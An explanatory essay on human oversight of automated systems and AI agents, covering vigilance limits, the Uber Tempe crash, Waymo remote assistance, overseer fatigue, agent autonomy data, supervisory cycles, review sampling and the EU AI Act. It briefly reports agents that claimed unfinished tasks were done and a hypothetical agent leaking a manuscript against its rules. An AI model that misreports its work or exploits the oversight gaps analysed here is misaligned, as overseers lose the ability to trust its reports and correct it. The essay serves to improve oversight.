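Monitoring an automated system is difficult. Citing Mackworth's vigilance studies, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator write a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge calls monitoring "an impossible task" if the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, who then has no good way to tell which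 of its decisions are wrong.

The paper is a short argument based on earlier research, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The vigilance limit comes from experiments. The studies it cites on manual skill compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they show what an operator could lose but not how quickly. The claim that later generations of operators would lack the skills of former manual operators was a prediction.

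Later researchers called the combined loss of skill and awareness the out-of-the-loop problem. The usual explanation is that someone who only watches takes in information passively, and so understands less of it than someone doing the work. In an experiment with 30 people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that removing people from carrying out a task made them worse at recovering when the automation failed. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the evidence on degrees of automation as sparse, with "somewhat mixed results", and the nuclear operators whom Jamieson and Skraaning studied became more aware of the situation as automation increased. The problem occurs in some settings, but its size probably depends on what the display shows and what the operator still has to do.

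Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because one that quietly compensates for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and she argues against building the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She concludes that the most successful automation may need the most spending on operator training, since its operators get the least practice.

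### A safety driver and a remote assistant

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car and must take over immediately when the automation goes wrong. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

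- About 6 seconds before impact, the driver looked down towards her phone, and she kept looking there for about 5 seconds.
- At 5.6 seconds, the car's sensors detected the woman. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and with each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path.
- At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a collision was imminent and then suppressed braking for one second.
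- At about 1 second, the driver looked up. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

Uber had built in the one-second delay because the software raised false alarms. In signal detection terms, Uber had set a high threshold for emergency braking and relied on the driver to respond when the software did not brake. The software also wouldn't brake just to reduce the impact of a crash it couldn't prevent. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Later tests suggested that a standard Volvo would have stopped in time or hit the woman at a much lower speed. The screen showed the driver no alert just before the crash, so she did not get the information the car had.

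According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. It also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully as they come to rely on it.

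The crash is weaker evidence for the half-hour vigilance limit than it might seem. It happened about 19 minutes into automated driving, and the driver had been streaming a video for the whole trip, so her attention didn't fade while she was trying to watch the road. The crash fits better with Bainbridge's remark that operators won't monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, because Uber's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times. Uber had a camera pointed at its drivers but made too little use of its tools for checking on them. After the crash, it kept Volvo's braking switched on and gradually removed the delay, which made the car less dependent on a driver's attention.

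The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a vehicle in driverless operation. The car keeps control and sends a question when the right way to proceed is unclear. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has about 70 remote staff on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, too many for one person to watch. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that these staff advise the car but don't steer it, and that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

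| | Safety driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| How she learns of a problem | By watching the road and the car | The car sends a question |
| Time to respond | A few seconds | As long as the car can safely wait |
| What she can do | Steer and brake | Give advice, which the car may reject |
| How the arrangement fails | She isn't looking, or reacts too late | She answers wrongly, or the car never asks |

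Remote assistance avoids the vigilance problem, but only if the car detects that it needs help. In Tempe, the repeated changes of classification would have been a good reason to request help, but a remote worker could hardly have understood the scene and replied in 5.6 seconds. Remote assistance works best when the car can wait safely. Several companies' cars pull over if they can't reach their remote staff, much as Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and inexpensive.

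A remote worker can give the wrong answer when an automated car stops and requests help. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes, in preliminary findings, a Waymo car that passed a school bus loading students in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car had stopped for the bus, but then other vehicles drove past. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the car sent a remote worker a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals." The worker answered no, and the car passed the bus.

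The car was behaving correctly until the worker's answer made it do otherwise. The wording of the question may have contributed, since "no" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. The worker also had only the information the car sent. Of the five conditions, either information availability or interpretation seems to have failed, but the preliminary account doesn't establish which.

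In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. About half of Waymo's remote staff are in the Philippines and need only a local licence, but the trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that this worker was in Michigan. Waymo says the typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Either delay would probably matter little for a car that had stopped beside a bus. This incident is therefore poor evidence that staff location matters, though it may matter in faster-moving situations.

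The incident is better evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. All seven that Markey's office questioned gave this assurance, but the car in this incident followed such advice. A car that requests help because it can't identify what is in front of it is also badly placed to detect a wrong answer.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff step in, so 43 cars per person could be a light workload or an impossible one. A worker would get about two questions an hour if each car sent one a day, but one every 84 seconds if each car sent one an hour. The companies' arrangements also differ more than the shared name suggests. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, which requires much more of them than answering a question.

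### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and messages faster than its user can read them, so she takes shortcuts. Some experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Approval fatigue makes this worse during a long session. Over months, the user also gets less practice at the work and loses the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Someone who uses an agent for an unfamiliar task may never acquire that knowledge.

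Finally, they argue that if a developer counts approvals as successes, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident output that is easy to skim. The next user then has even less reason to look closely.

There is less evidence for each successive step. Decades of research show that people accept wrong suggestions from automated systems and lose track of what is happening when they only watch. As evidence that people lose thinking skills, Mitchell and colleagues cite findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were delegating a task, not overseeing an agent, and a difference in brain activity doesn't by itself show that anyone has become a worse overseer. Much of the evidence about agents consists of developers' own accounts and early studies. The training loop is an inference, which Mitchell and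 colleagues call "potential", and it would operate only where a company trained on approvals without checking their quality some other way.

A better test would be to plant errors in agents' work for a year and record whether the same overseers caught fewer as the year went on. If their detection rate recovered after a week off, the cause would probably be fatigue. If it didn't, loss of skill would be more likely.

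One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions while the person tries to keep up, and that agents are improving faster than research on their users is advancing. The tasks do differ, but that doesn't show that people can't adapt, and self-reports of poor concentration are weak evidence about what will happen after several years of practice.

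Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The reply is that this is partly true, but an explanation helps only someone who still has the knowledge and attention to examine it, and it can increase misplaced trust. Better tools also can't fix a job in which the overseer works too long or lacks the relevant expertise.

The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that a flexible agent serving people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes. They add that training on human preferences isn't enough if the people giving those preferences have stopped checking. This last argument is persuasive for companies that rely on ordinary users' ratings, but less so for companies that audit their training signals independently.

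Some of their remedies would be worthwhile even if the skill loss turned out to be small. A user could record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor her judgement. She could also regularly do the work without AI, similar to Bainbridge's period of manual control in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to test an overseer, which may conflict with Bainbridge's warning that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. A company would therefore have to keep such tests rare or tell people about them afterwards.

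### Planning with an agent and redirecting it

Coding agents often provide directability, meaning that a user can redirect the agent while it works as well as watch and stop it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a slow web page. The agent proposes either storing results for reuse or rewriting a database query, and she chooses the rewrite. Later she sees it editing a table that another team depends on, so she interrupts, explains the restriction, and has it continue from there. She was in the loop for the choice of approach, if the agent couldn't proceed without her answer, and on the loop for the edit.

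Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how people and Claude Code divide decisions, based on about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, which concern how to carry out the work. Claude took about 10 actions per instruction, compared with about 8 when the user made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Users and Claude therefore keep planning together through a typical session of about four exchanges, but much of the work happens between those exchanges.

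Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

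Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the numbers, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns were still uninterrupted. One would also expect some rise without any extra vigilance, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer redirect the agent at a prompt and have to interrupt it instead.

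Users' reasons for interrupting show more about what they are watching for. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Danger isn't among the five common reasons that Anthropic lists. Users are evidently paying some attention, though mostly to whether the work is going well. That counts against the most pessimistic version of Mitchell and colleagues' argument. The data don't show how many harmful actions went uninterrupted, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from them.

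Claude Code also stops on its own to consult the user, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and sought approval or confirmation for an action in only 11%. Like a remote assistant, the user doesn't have to notice the problem herself in these cases, but she depends on the software to ask at the right moment. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

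These figures are limited because Claude classified the reasons for stopping, and because the experienced users chose to keep using the product and may have supervised differently from the beginning. Anthropic has also since made auto mode the default on most plans, so many new users now start without routine approval prompts. They may not learn what the agent tends to get wrong as earlier users did, by approving its actions one at a time.

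Knowledge of the task seems to help people redirect an agent. Anthropic found that, among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices, after adjusting for the kind and value of the work. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions, while other users abandoned 5% to 7%. The comparison is partly circular, because the model that rated expertise gave higher ratings to users who corrected Claude. Most of the benefit came between the novice and intermediate levels, so users may be able to lose some expertise before they become much worse at steering the agent.

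## Limits set in advance and review afterwards

Watching a system and redirecting it is only part of a supervisor's job. In the 1980s Thomas Sheridan, the engineer behind the ten levels of automation, described a longer cycle that starts before the machine runs and continues after it stops. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, list five functions:

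- **Plan**: decide what the machine should do and when it should stop.
- **Teach**: turn the plan into instructions for the computer.
- **Monitor**: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- **Intervene**: break into the automatic operation to stop a task or deal with an emergency.
- **Learn**: use the experience to plan better next time.

Feedback in the cycle is almost immediate while the supervisor monitors and adjusts, slower when she intervenes and gives new instructions, and slowest when she learns something that changes the plan.

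The list varies slightly between Sheridan's texts. The workshop report uses "instructing" where later authors use "teaching". *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six functions because he separates monitoring the machine from discovering that it has failed or finished. This separation makes sense because a person can watch a screen for an hour without noticing that anything is wrong.

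Baum and colleagues apply the five functions to AI agents. A person plans and teaches when she configures the agent, monitors and intervenes while it acts, and learns when she inspects the results. The more the agent does by itself, the less she can monitor it without losing the benefit of delegating, so more of her supervision has to happen before and after it acts.

Managers already delegate to people in roughly this way, by setting goals and constraints and later assessing the results. But a new human assistant learns much of what matters from training and colleagues, and a manager can ask him whether he understands why something is important. Neither is reliable with an AI agent, so its user has to write down much of what she would leave unsaid with a person.

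### Single actions and overall patterns

The research leader whose agent handles her correspondence could try to check every action. At 30 items an hour, the agent would make 240 decisions in an eight-hour day, and checking each for 30 seconds would take her two hours. Even then she might miss the main problem. Baum and colleagues imagine that the agent declines many meetings over a week, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the declined requests come from them. She would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she couldn't see it from any single refusal.

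She could review overall patterns instead. Baum and colleagues consider this too coarse to express what she cares about, and too late for harms that become visible only after they have built up. If she sees that 18 meetings were declined, she won't know how many were with students unless she thinks to count those separately.

They explain what is missing using the theory of meaningful human control, which sets two conditions. *Tracking* requires that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. *Tracing* requires at least one person in the system's design or use who understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every pedestrian and junction but still fail to track its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the agent responds to full calendar slots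 but not to the research leader's commitment to her students.

This is a good argument against relying on either kind of review alone, but a weaker one for writing things down first. Aggregate review, such as a weekly table of refusals by type of correspondent, would have exposed the problem. In their example, the research leader has to see what the agent did before she discovers that she never wrote down her commitment to students. Her instructions therefore protect the students only from the second week, and only if she reviews the first week's actions.

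### One cycle of the correspondence agent

The cycle begins with a written statement of the conditions under which the agent may act, which Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, and the research leader's first version might include these entries.

| Content | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep the calendar workable, and put research collaborations before press requests |
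| Authorisation boundaries | May decline meetings, but may not accept paid work |
| Considerations | Unpublished work is confidential; collaborators deserve a prompt reply |
| Escalation triggers | Ask her about legal matters, and whenever two priorities conflict |

The considerations help the agent handle cases the rules don't anticipate. A rule that lets the agent decline unsolicited media requests works until a long-standing collaborator writes to the research leader as a journalist. The agent will turn him away if it has only the rule, but may recognise an exception if it also knows the reason for the rule. The research leader can test her draft on simulated messages before giving the agent access to her real ones.

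The agent then works for a week. The agenda only states what she wants, so other mechanisms are supposed to keep the agent within it: its training, limits built into its software, and outside controls such as restricted permissions.

Suppose the agent receives 20 meeting requests from students and 40 from other people. It declines 12 of the students' requests (60%) and 6 of the others (15%). It also forwards an unpublished manuscript to six researchers who each had a plausible reason to ask for it.

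On Friday she inspects the record and finds that she never wrote down a commitment to students. She also finds that "confidential" didn't make clear whether a fellow researcher may see a draft, so the agent had to guess. Other people, such as a student who went without supervision that week, may find problems that she doesn't. Baum and colleagues want those affected to be able to challenge what the agent did, which requires access to the relevant record and someone obliged to listen.

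She then revises the agenda to require the agent to keep three hours a week free for students and to ask her before sending any unpublished manuscript. The following Friday she checks whether students' requests are being refused less often. If they aren't, and the students asked for similar times, the agent is probably not tracking the agenda, however sensible the new wording is.

Baum and colleagues expect people to review their limits at several intervals, from a question during a session to a broader rewrite when their job changes, and admit that this is demanding. Faas and colleagues expect setting limits to be more varied work than reading logs, but note that nobody has yet studied this form of oversight empirically. The closest evidence, Yan's experiment with permission rules set beforehand, is discouraging. But its participants could not revise their rules after seeing the results,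 and revision is supposed to make the method work.

### Four places where the cycle can fail

Baum and colleagues link each kind of failure to the person or company that has to answer for it. The examples here apply their categories to the correspondence agent.

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The research leader leaves her students out of the agenda | The research leader |
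| Translation | The software turns "decline press requests, except from collaborators" into a plain block on journalists | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has the correct rule but sends the manuscript anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | She skips the Friday review, or the log is too confusing to read | The research leader if she skips it, the provider if the log is unusable |

Translation and compliance failures may look identical to the research leader, because in both cases the agent did something that the agenda ruled out. To tell them apart, she needs a record of the instructions that reached the agent. Responsibility is also harder to divide in many real cases. If she connected the agent to a file store that she could have kept separate, she and the provider may both have contributed to the leak. Baum and colleagues allow for this by treating each as fully answerable, rather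 than assigning each a percentage of the blame.

The cycle works only if the agenda preserves reasons and exceptions, she can compare the agent's record with it, and her revisions reliably change what the agent does. A million machine-readable explanations would fail the second condition if she could never read them all. Baum and colleagues also cite tests in which deployed agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. She would miss such failures if she relied on the agent's reports, so she has to check the sent mail and calendar directly.

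They think current agents don't meet these requirements in any demanding sense. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and can't yet support it, organisations should postpone using them. This is a strict condition, because a company couldn't make up for an unreadable log by assigning more people to read it.

### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Two research leaders might give their agents the same careful agenda. One agent happens to receive an unusual request and leaks a manuscript, while the other never receives one. It seems unfair to treat only the first leader as negligent. Philosophers use the term *moral luck* for cases like this, where how we judge people depends partly on things outside their control.

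Baum and colleagues reply by separating answerability from blame. The research leader owes an explanation for harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this *strict moral answerability*. She is not open to blame if she can show that the agenda was sound, or that it had a gap she couldn't reasonably have known about. Baum and colleagues accept that this view redistributes luck without removing it.

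The reply prevents bad luck from automatically counting as a fault, but luck still affects who has to explain herself, since people rarely demand an explanation when nothing has gone wrong. Routine inspection would reduce this effect a little by exposing the same gap in both agendas before either caused a leak.

Another objection is that agendas, inspection records and revision histories can create an illusion of control. An organisation could produce all of them without changing what its agent does. Baum and colleagues concede that they can't prevent this illusion, but argue that their framework makes it easier to identify. A real agenda contains reasons as well as a checklist, a real inspection covers patterns of behaviour, and the person in charge remains answerable whether or not the paperwork is complete.

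This is only a partial answer, because someone still has to do the inspection, and even a well-written agenda can sit unused for a year. A more practical check would be to ask which entry changed after the last inspection and what the agent did differently as a result. An organisation that can't answer after months of use either has an unusually good agenda or isn't really inspecting anything.

### What the tutors experienced

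Faas and colleagues followed a statistics course in which tutors regularly reviewed a learning assistant's interactions with students after they took place. There were 2,493 interactions, far too many for the eight tutors to follow live. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

By the first workshop the tutors found the work repetitive. One described giving feedback on bad behaviour as "a dopamine hit", but others found the task boring or thought it had little to do with tutoring. In week nine Faas and colleagues introduced six changes:

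- a filter for choosing conversations, for example by length
- a way to save conversations for later
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- a way to message the student concerned
- a revised prompt for the assistant, based on the tutors' earlier feedback, which told it to keep explanations of context short and give away less in its hints.

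The tutors valued the filter and the sharing page most. Between the workshops, ratings of mastery (how well they understood the job and how they were doing at it) rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. The sharing page gave tutors a sense of community, but only one rated the work as more social than before. One tutor used the student messages to send corrections meant for the AI.

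The new interface didn't resolve the tutors' doubts about whether their feedback mattered, because that feedback had led to only one revision of the assistant. The tutors also still had no standard for a good answer. One noticed that a problem in one chat was the opposite of the problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that somebody has to decide how the assistant should behave, and that a better interface can't replace that decision. In the terms of the correspondence example, the tutors had no shared agenda for inspecting the system, and their inspections rarely led to a revision.

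Some tutors found the work more rewarding because they enjoyed learning from the assistant's conversations. But a reviewer who learns her standards from a system may become less able to judge it independently.

The study had only eight tutors, no comparison group and about three weeks on the new interface, so it can't establish how much each change helped. It measured the tutors' experience of the work, so it doesn't show whether they became better at finding mistakes.

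### How many cases to review

The filter made the tutors' work more interesting, but it would make their reviews a poor guide to how often the assistant failed. If tutors prefer long conversations and most failures occur in short ones, they could read hundreds of conversations without finding a typical failure. Reviewing a random sample of conversations avoids this problem.

Suppose 1% of an assistant's conversations contain a failure. A randomly chosen conversation is fine with probability 0.99, so the chance that *n* of them are all fine is 0.99*ⁿ*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, a reviewer needs

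1 − 0.99*ⁿ* ≥ 0.95, or *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

She must therefore read 299 conversations. The tutors had to review at least 40 a week between them, and at that pace 299 would take about seven and a half weeks. One week's 40 conversations would have only a 33% chance of including a failure.

By the same formula, if the tutors read 40 random conversations and found nothing wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 7.2% at the 95% confidence level. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the formula for small drug trials and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because nobody in the trial was harmed.

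The figure of 299 assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure she reads. If she recognises only some of them, she needs more cases.

| Share of failures the reviewer recognises | Cases needed at a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 80% | 373 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 13.6% | 2,202 |

The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked. Reading logs is a different task, so the row only illustrates how much inattention could weaken review. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same kind of adjustment for a 5% failure rate: the minimum rises from 59 transcripts to about 75 if people catch 80% of violations.

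The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and that the sample covers the right period. If an update on Thursday causes all the failures, reviewing conversations from Monday to Wednesday won't reveal them. Repeating a task once isn't enough either, because agents don't behave the same way every time. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent caused damage in 4 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, eight runs in a row would show no damage about a third of the time.

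Random selection is inefficient when reviewers already know where the danger is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) therefore allows auditors to choose work by importance or warning signs, but recommends selecting some at random so they can follow trends. The tutors could similarly have reviewed two random conversations a week and three of their own choice.

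### What review can't undo

A review on Friday can't prevent a failure that happened on Tuesday. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can still repair the result. The research leader can apologise to a student and offer another meeting, provided she finds the refusal before the student's deadline. If six researchers have read a manuscript, they will still remember what they read even if she asks them to delete it.

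More frequent review limits how often a mistake recurs. The expected number of harmful actions before a correction is roughly

actions per day × share that are harmful × days until the correction takes effect

If the agent handles 240 items a day and one in 1,000 leaks something confidential, an average of 1.2 leaks will occur if correction takes five working days. That average rises to 4.8 if correction takes 20 days and falls to about 0.24 if it takes one. Faster review greatly reduces the expected number of leaks, but it can't guarantee that the first one won't happen. These figures assume that the reviewer notices the problem at the first opportunity and that the revised rule works.

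Actions that nobody can reverse have to be checked before they take effect. The agent could hold outgoing attachments until the research leader reviews them at the end of the day. This would delay some harmless messages, but she could stop a leak before it happened. When even a short delay is impossible, people can only set limits in advance. For example, nobody can approve an emergency stop in time, but Baum and Laux point out that a person can adjust the braking system's sensitivity beforehand.

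Limits set in advance can also fail, because the research leader may not foresee the harmful case. An instruction to ask before doing anything irreversible covers more cases than a list of prohibited actions, but it depends on the agent recognising which actions are irreversible. The agent may not recognise that forwarding a file to a colleague is irreversible. Giving the agent no access to the manuscripts folder would be safer.

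## How the human role is written into designs and law

Software can enforce a limit such as "no access to the manuscripts folder" exactly as written, but rules about people leave more open. The rule "a senior colleague reviews the agent's work" doesn't specify which colleague, how much of the work she sees, or whether she can change anything before it takes effect, so two managers could follow it and give the reviewer very different jobs.

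A usable specification has to state who oversees the system, what they see, when they look, what they may do, how quickly they must act, and who takes over cases they can't resolve. These requirements depend on each other. For example, a technician who can stop a system within a minute offers little protection if she checks it only once a month.

### A form with twelve fields

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a documentation template. Four fields describe the task layer, four describe the oversight layer, and four follow the steps of the oversight loop. The designer fills in the last eight fields separately for each relevant layer (real-time, systemic or compliance).

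One of their four worked cases concerns an employer whose AI system scores recorded job interviews. In condensed form, it looks like this.

| Field | What the designer writes down | Hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Goals, risks, measurable outcomes | Judge how well applicants fit a job, without unfair discrimination |
| AI system | Functions, inputs, outputs, autonomy, known failures | Transcribes videos and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100%; poor audio causes errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English |
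| People | Skills, discretion, responsibilities | A trained hiring manager decides whom to invite and may ignore the score |
| Organisation | Reporting lines and rules | She reports to a group leader and is responsible for finishing quickly |
| Oversight task | Purpose, goals, ways oversight could fail | Check scores for individuals and groups; errors may go unnoticed because there are many applicants and little time |
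| Oversight technology | Tools, signals, ways the tools could fail | A warning tool for audio and transcription errors; a dashboard with fairness measures |
| Oversight personnel | Skills, authority, responsibilities | The hiring manager (real-time), a technician (systemic), compliance officers |
| Oversight organisation | Procedures and reporting channels | The three layers report problems to one another |
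| Monitor | Signals, how to interpret them, how often | Single recordings; shifts in scores between groups; reported problems |
| Assess risk | How overseers judge the danger | Whether transcription errors make the score unsuitable for an applicant |
| Decide | Rules or judgement, and what to record | Each overseer uses her training and discretion, and reports to the others |
| Intervene | Types of action and their timing | The manager ignores a score; the technician or compliance officers stop the scoring |

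This published case lists who the overseers are, what they watch and whom they inform, but it has no entry for their authority, how often they look, or when they must intervene. Gaube and colleagues let users of the form leave out whatever seems irrelevant, and deliberately kept the differences between their four cases. This flexibility makes the form practical for a workshop, but it also lets a team skip the hardest questions.

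The template has no field for a deadline. Suppose the employer scores 200 interviews a week and the technician checks her dashboard every four weeks. A fault could affect 800 applicants before she sees it, even if the team filled in every field correctly.

The air traffic control case is more specific. Controllers monitor continuously and can override a recommendation immediately or switch off a malfunctioning tool. Staff in the systemic layer review trends weekly or monthly and respond to incidents. The case describes oversight as part of controlling traffic, which fits awkwardly into a form with separate sections for the task and its oversight.

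In the insulin case, the form is useful because it lets a designer compare two entries. An automated pump often adjusts a patient's insulin while she sleeps, yet she is also its main real-time overseer and is supposed to monitor it continuously. The comparison shows that her safety overnight depends on an alarm that gets louder until she wakes up, and that a flat phone battery could remove her from oversight altogether.

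### Two overseers, each waiting for the other

Gaube and colleagues report that documenting roles and decision thresholds in the hiring case revealed a risk that responsibility would be spread across two formally designated overseers. They concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions. The published case lists three oversight roles and no thresholds, so it is unclear which two overseers they meant.

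The technician and the compliance officer are likely to wait for each other to act, because both can stop the scoring and each reports to the other. Suppose average scores for applicants with a foreign accent fall by ten points in a week. The technician reports the drop and waits for the compliance officer to decide whether it is unfair. The compliance officer assumes it is a technical fault and waits for the technician to check the transcripts. The system keeps scoring people while they wait, even though both have done what the form requires.

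A better entry might read, "The technician stops the scoring the same day if the gap exceeds eight points, and the compliance officer decides when it restarts." The eight-point threshold would need justification, but everyone would know who had to act.

The finding suggests that filling in the form can expose a problem that a list of job titles would hide. The evidence is modest, though, because members of the author team completed all four cases and didn't compare the results with what an ordinary design review would have found.

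### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example, so the interview scorer would almost certainly count. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, so the employer couldn't avoid the classification by pointing to its hiring manager. This removes one incentive for humanwashing.

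The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, such as the warning about bad audio, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a trained person watch every interview that triggers a warning. It can also do both.

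The provider must supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column shows how they apply to the interview scorer.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that poor audio lowers scores, and notice an unusual run of low ones |
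| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Remember that seeing "38%" first may colour how an interview looks |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 70% does and doesn't mean |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Invite an applicant despite a low score |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the scoring of a whole batch |

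In the hiring case, the manager can override a score, but only the other two overseers can stop the system. Article 14 doesn't state whether each overseer needs all five abilities or whether a team can divide them. Dividing them seems reasonable, provided that before she sends out rejections, the manager can reach someone who can stop the system.

Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of the five requirements, because a person can know about the bias and still be subject to it. Similarly, developers who knew about the risks of agents still approved actions without checking them closely. A provider could formally meet the requirement with a warning message, but hiding the score until the manager has formed her own view would probably help more.

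Of the six questions, Article 14 gives the most detail on what overseers may do. It sets no response time or escalation route, and it leaves others to decide who the overseers are. This is understandable in a law that covers both exam scoring and surgical robots, but it means a company can't use the article as a specification.

Article 14 is much more precise about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, both people are in the loop, whereas the general powers to override and stop a system fit someone on the loop.

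The word "separately" matters because two people who each wrongly confirm 10% of false matches will both confirm only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if the second person always copies the first. The law also allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so the exceptions may remove the second check where people need it most.

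### The deployer's duties in Article 26

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

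"Support" could turn out to be the most demanding of these words. The hiring case already lists limited time as a reason errors may go unnoticed. If the manager has 200 interviews to assess by Friday and each takes 15 minutes to watch, she would need 50 hours to check them all. Even if the provider built an excellent override button and the employer trained her well, she would still have to accept most scores without checking them. The employer should then reduce the number of interviews or add staff, though Article 26 sets no ratio of overseers to cases.

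The missing entry for authority in the hiring case would also be a problem under Article 26. If an employer has not decided whether its technician can stop the scoring without permission, it will struggle to show that she has the authority the article requires.

### When the duties begin

These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets two new dates for them to start applying.

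- From **2 December 2027**, the rules apply to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education and credit scoring.
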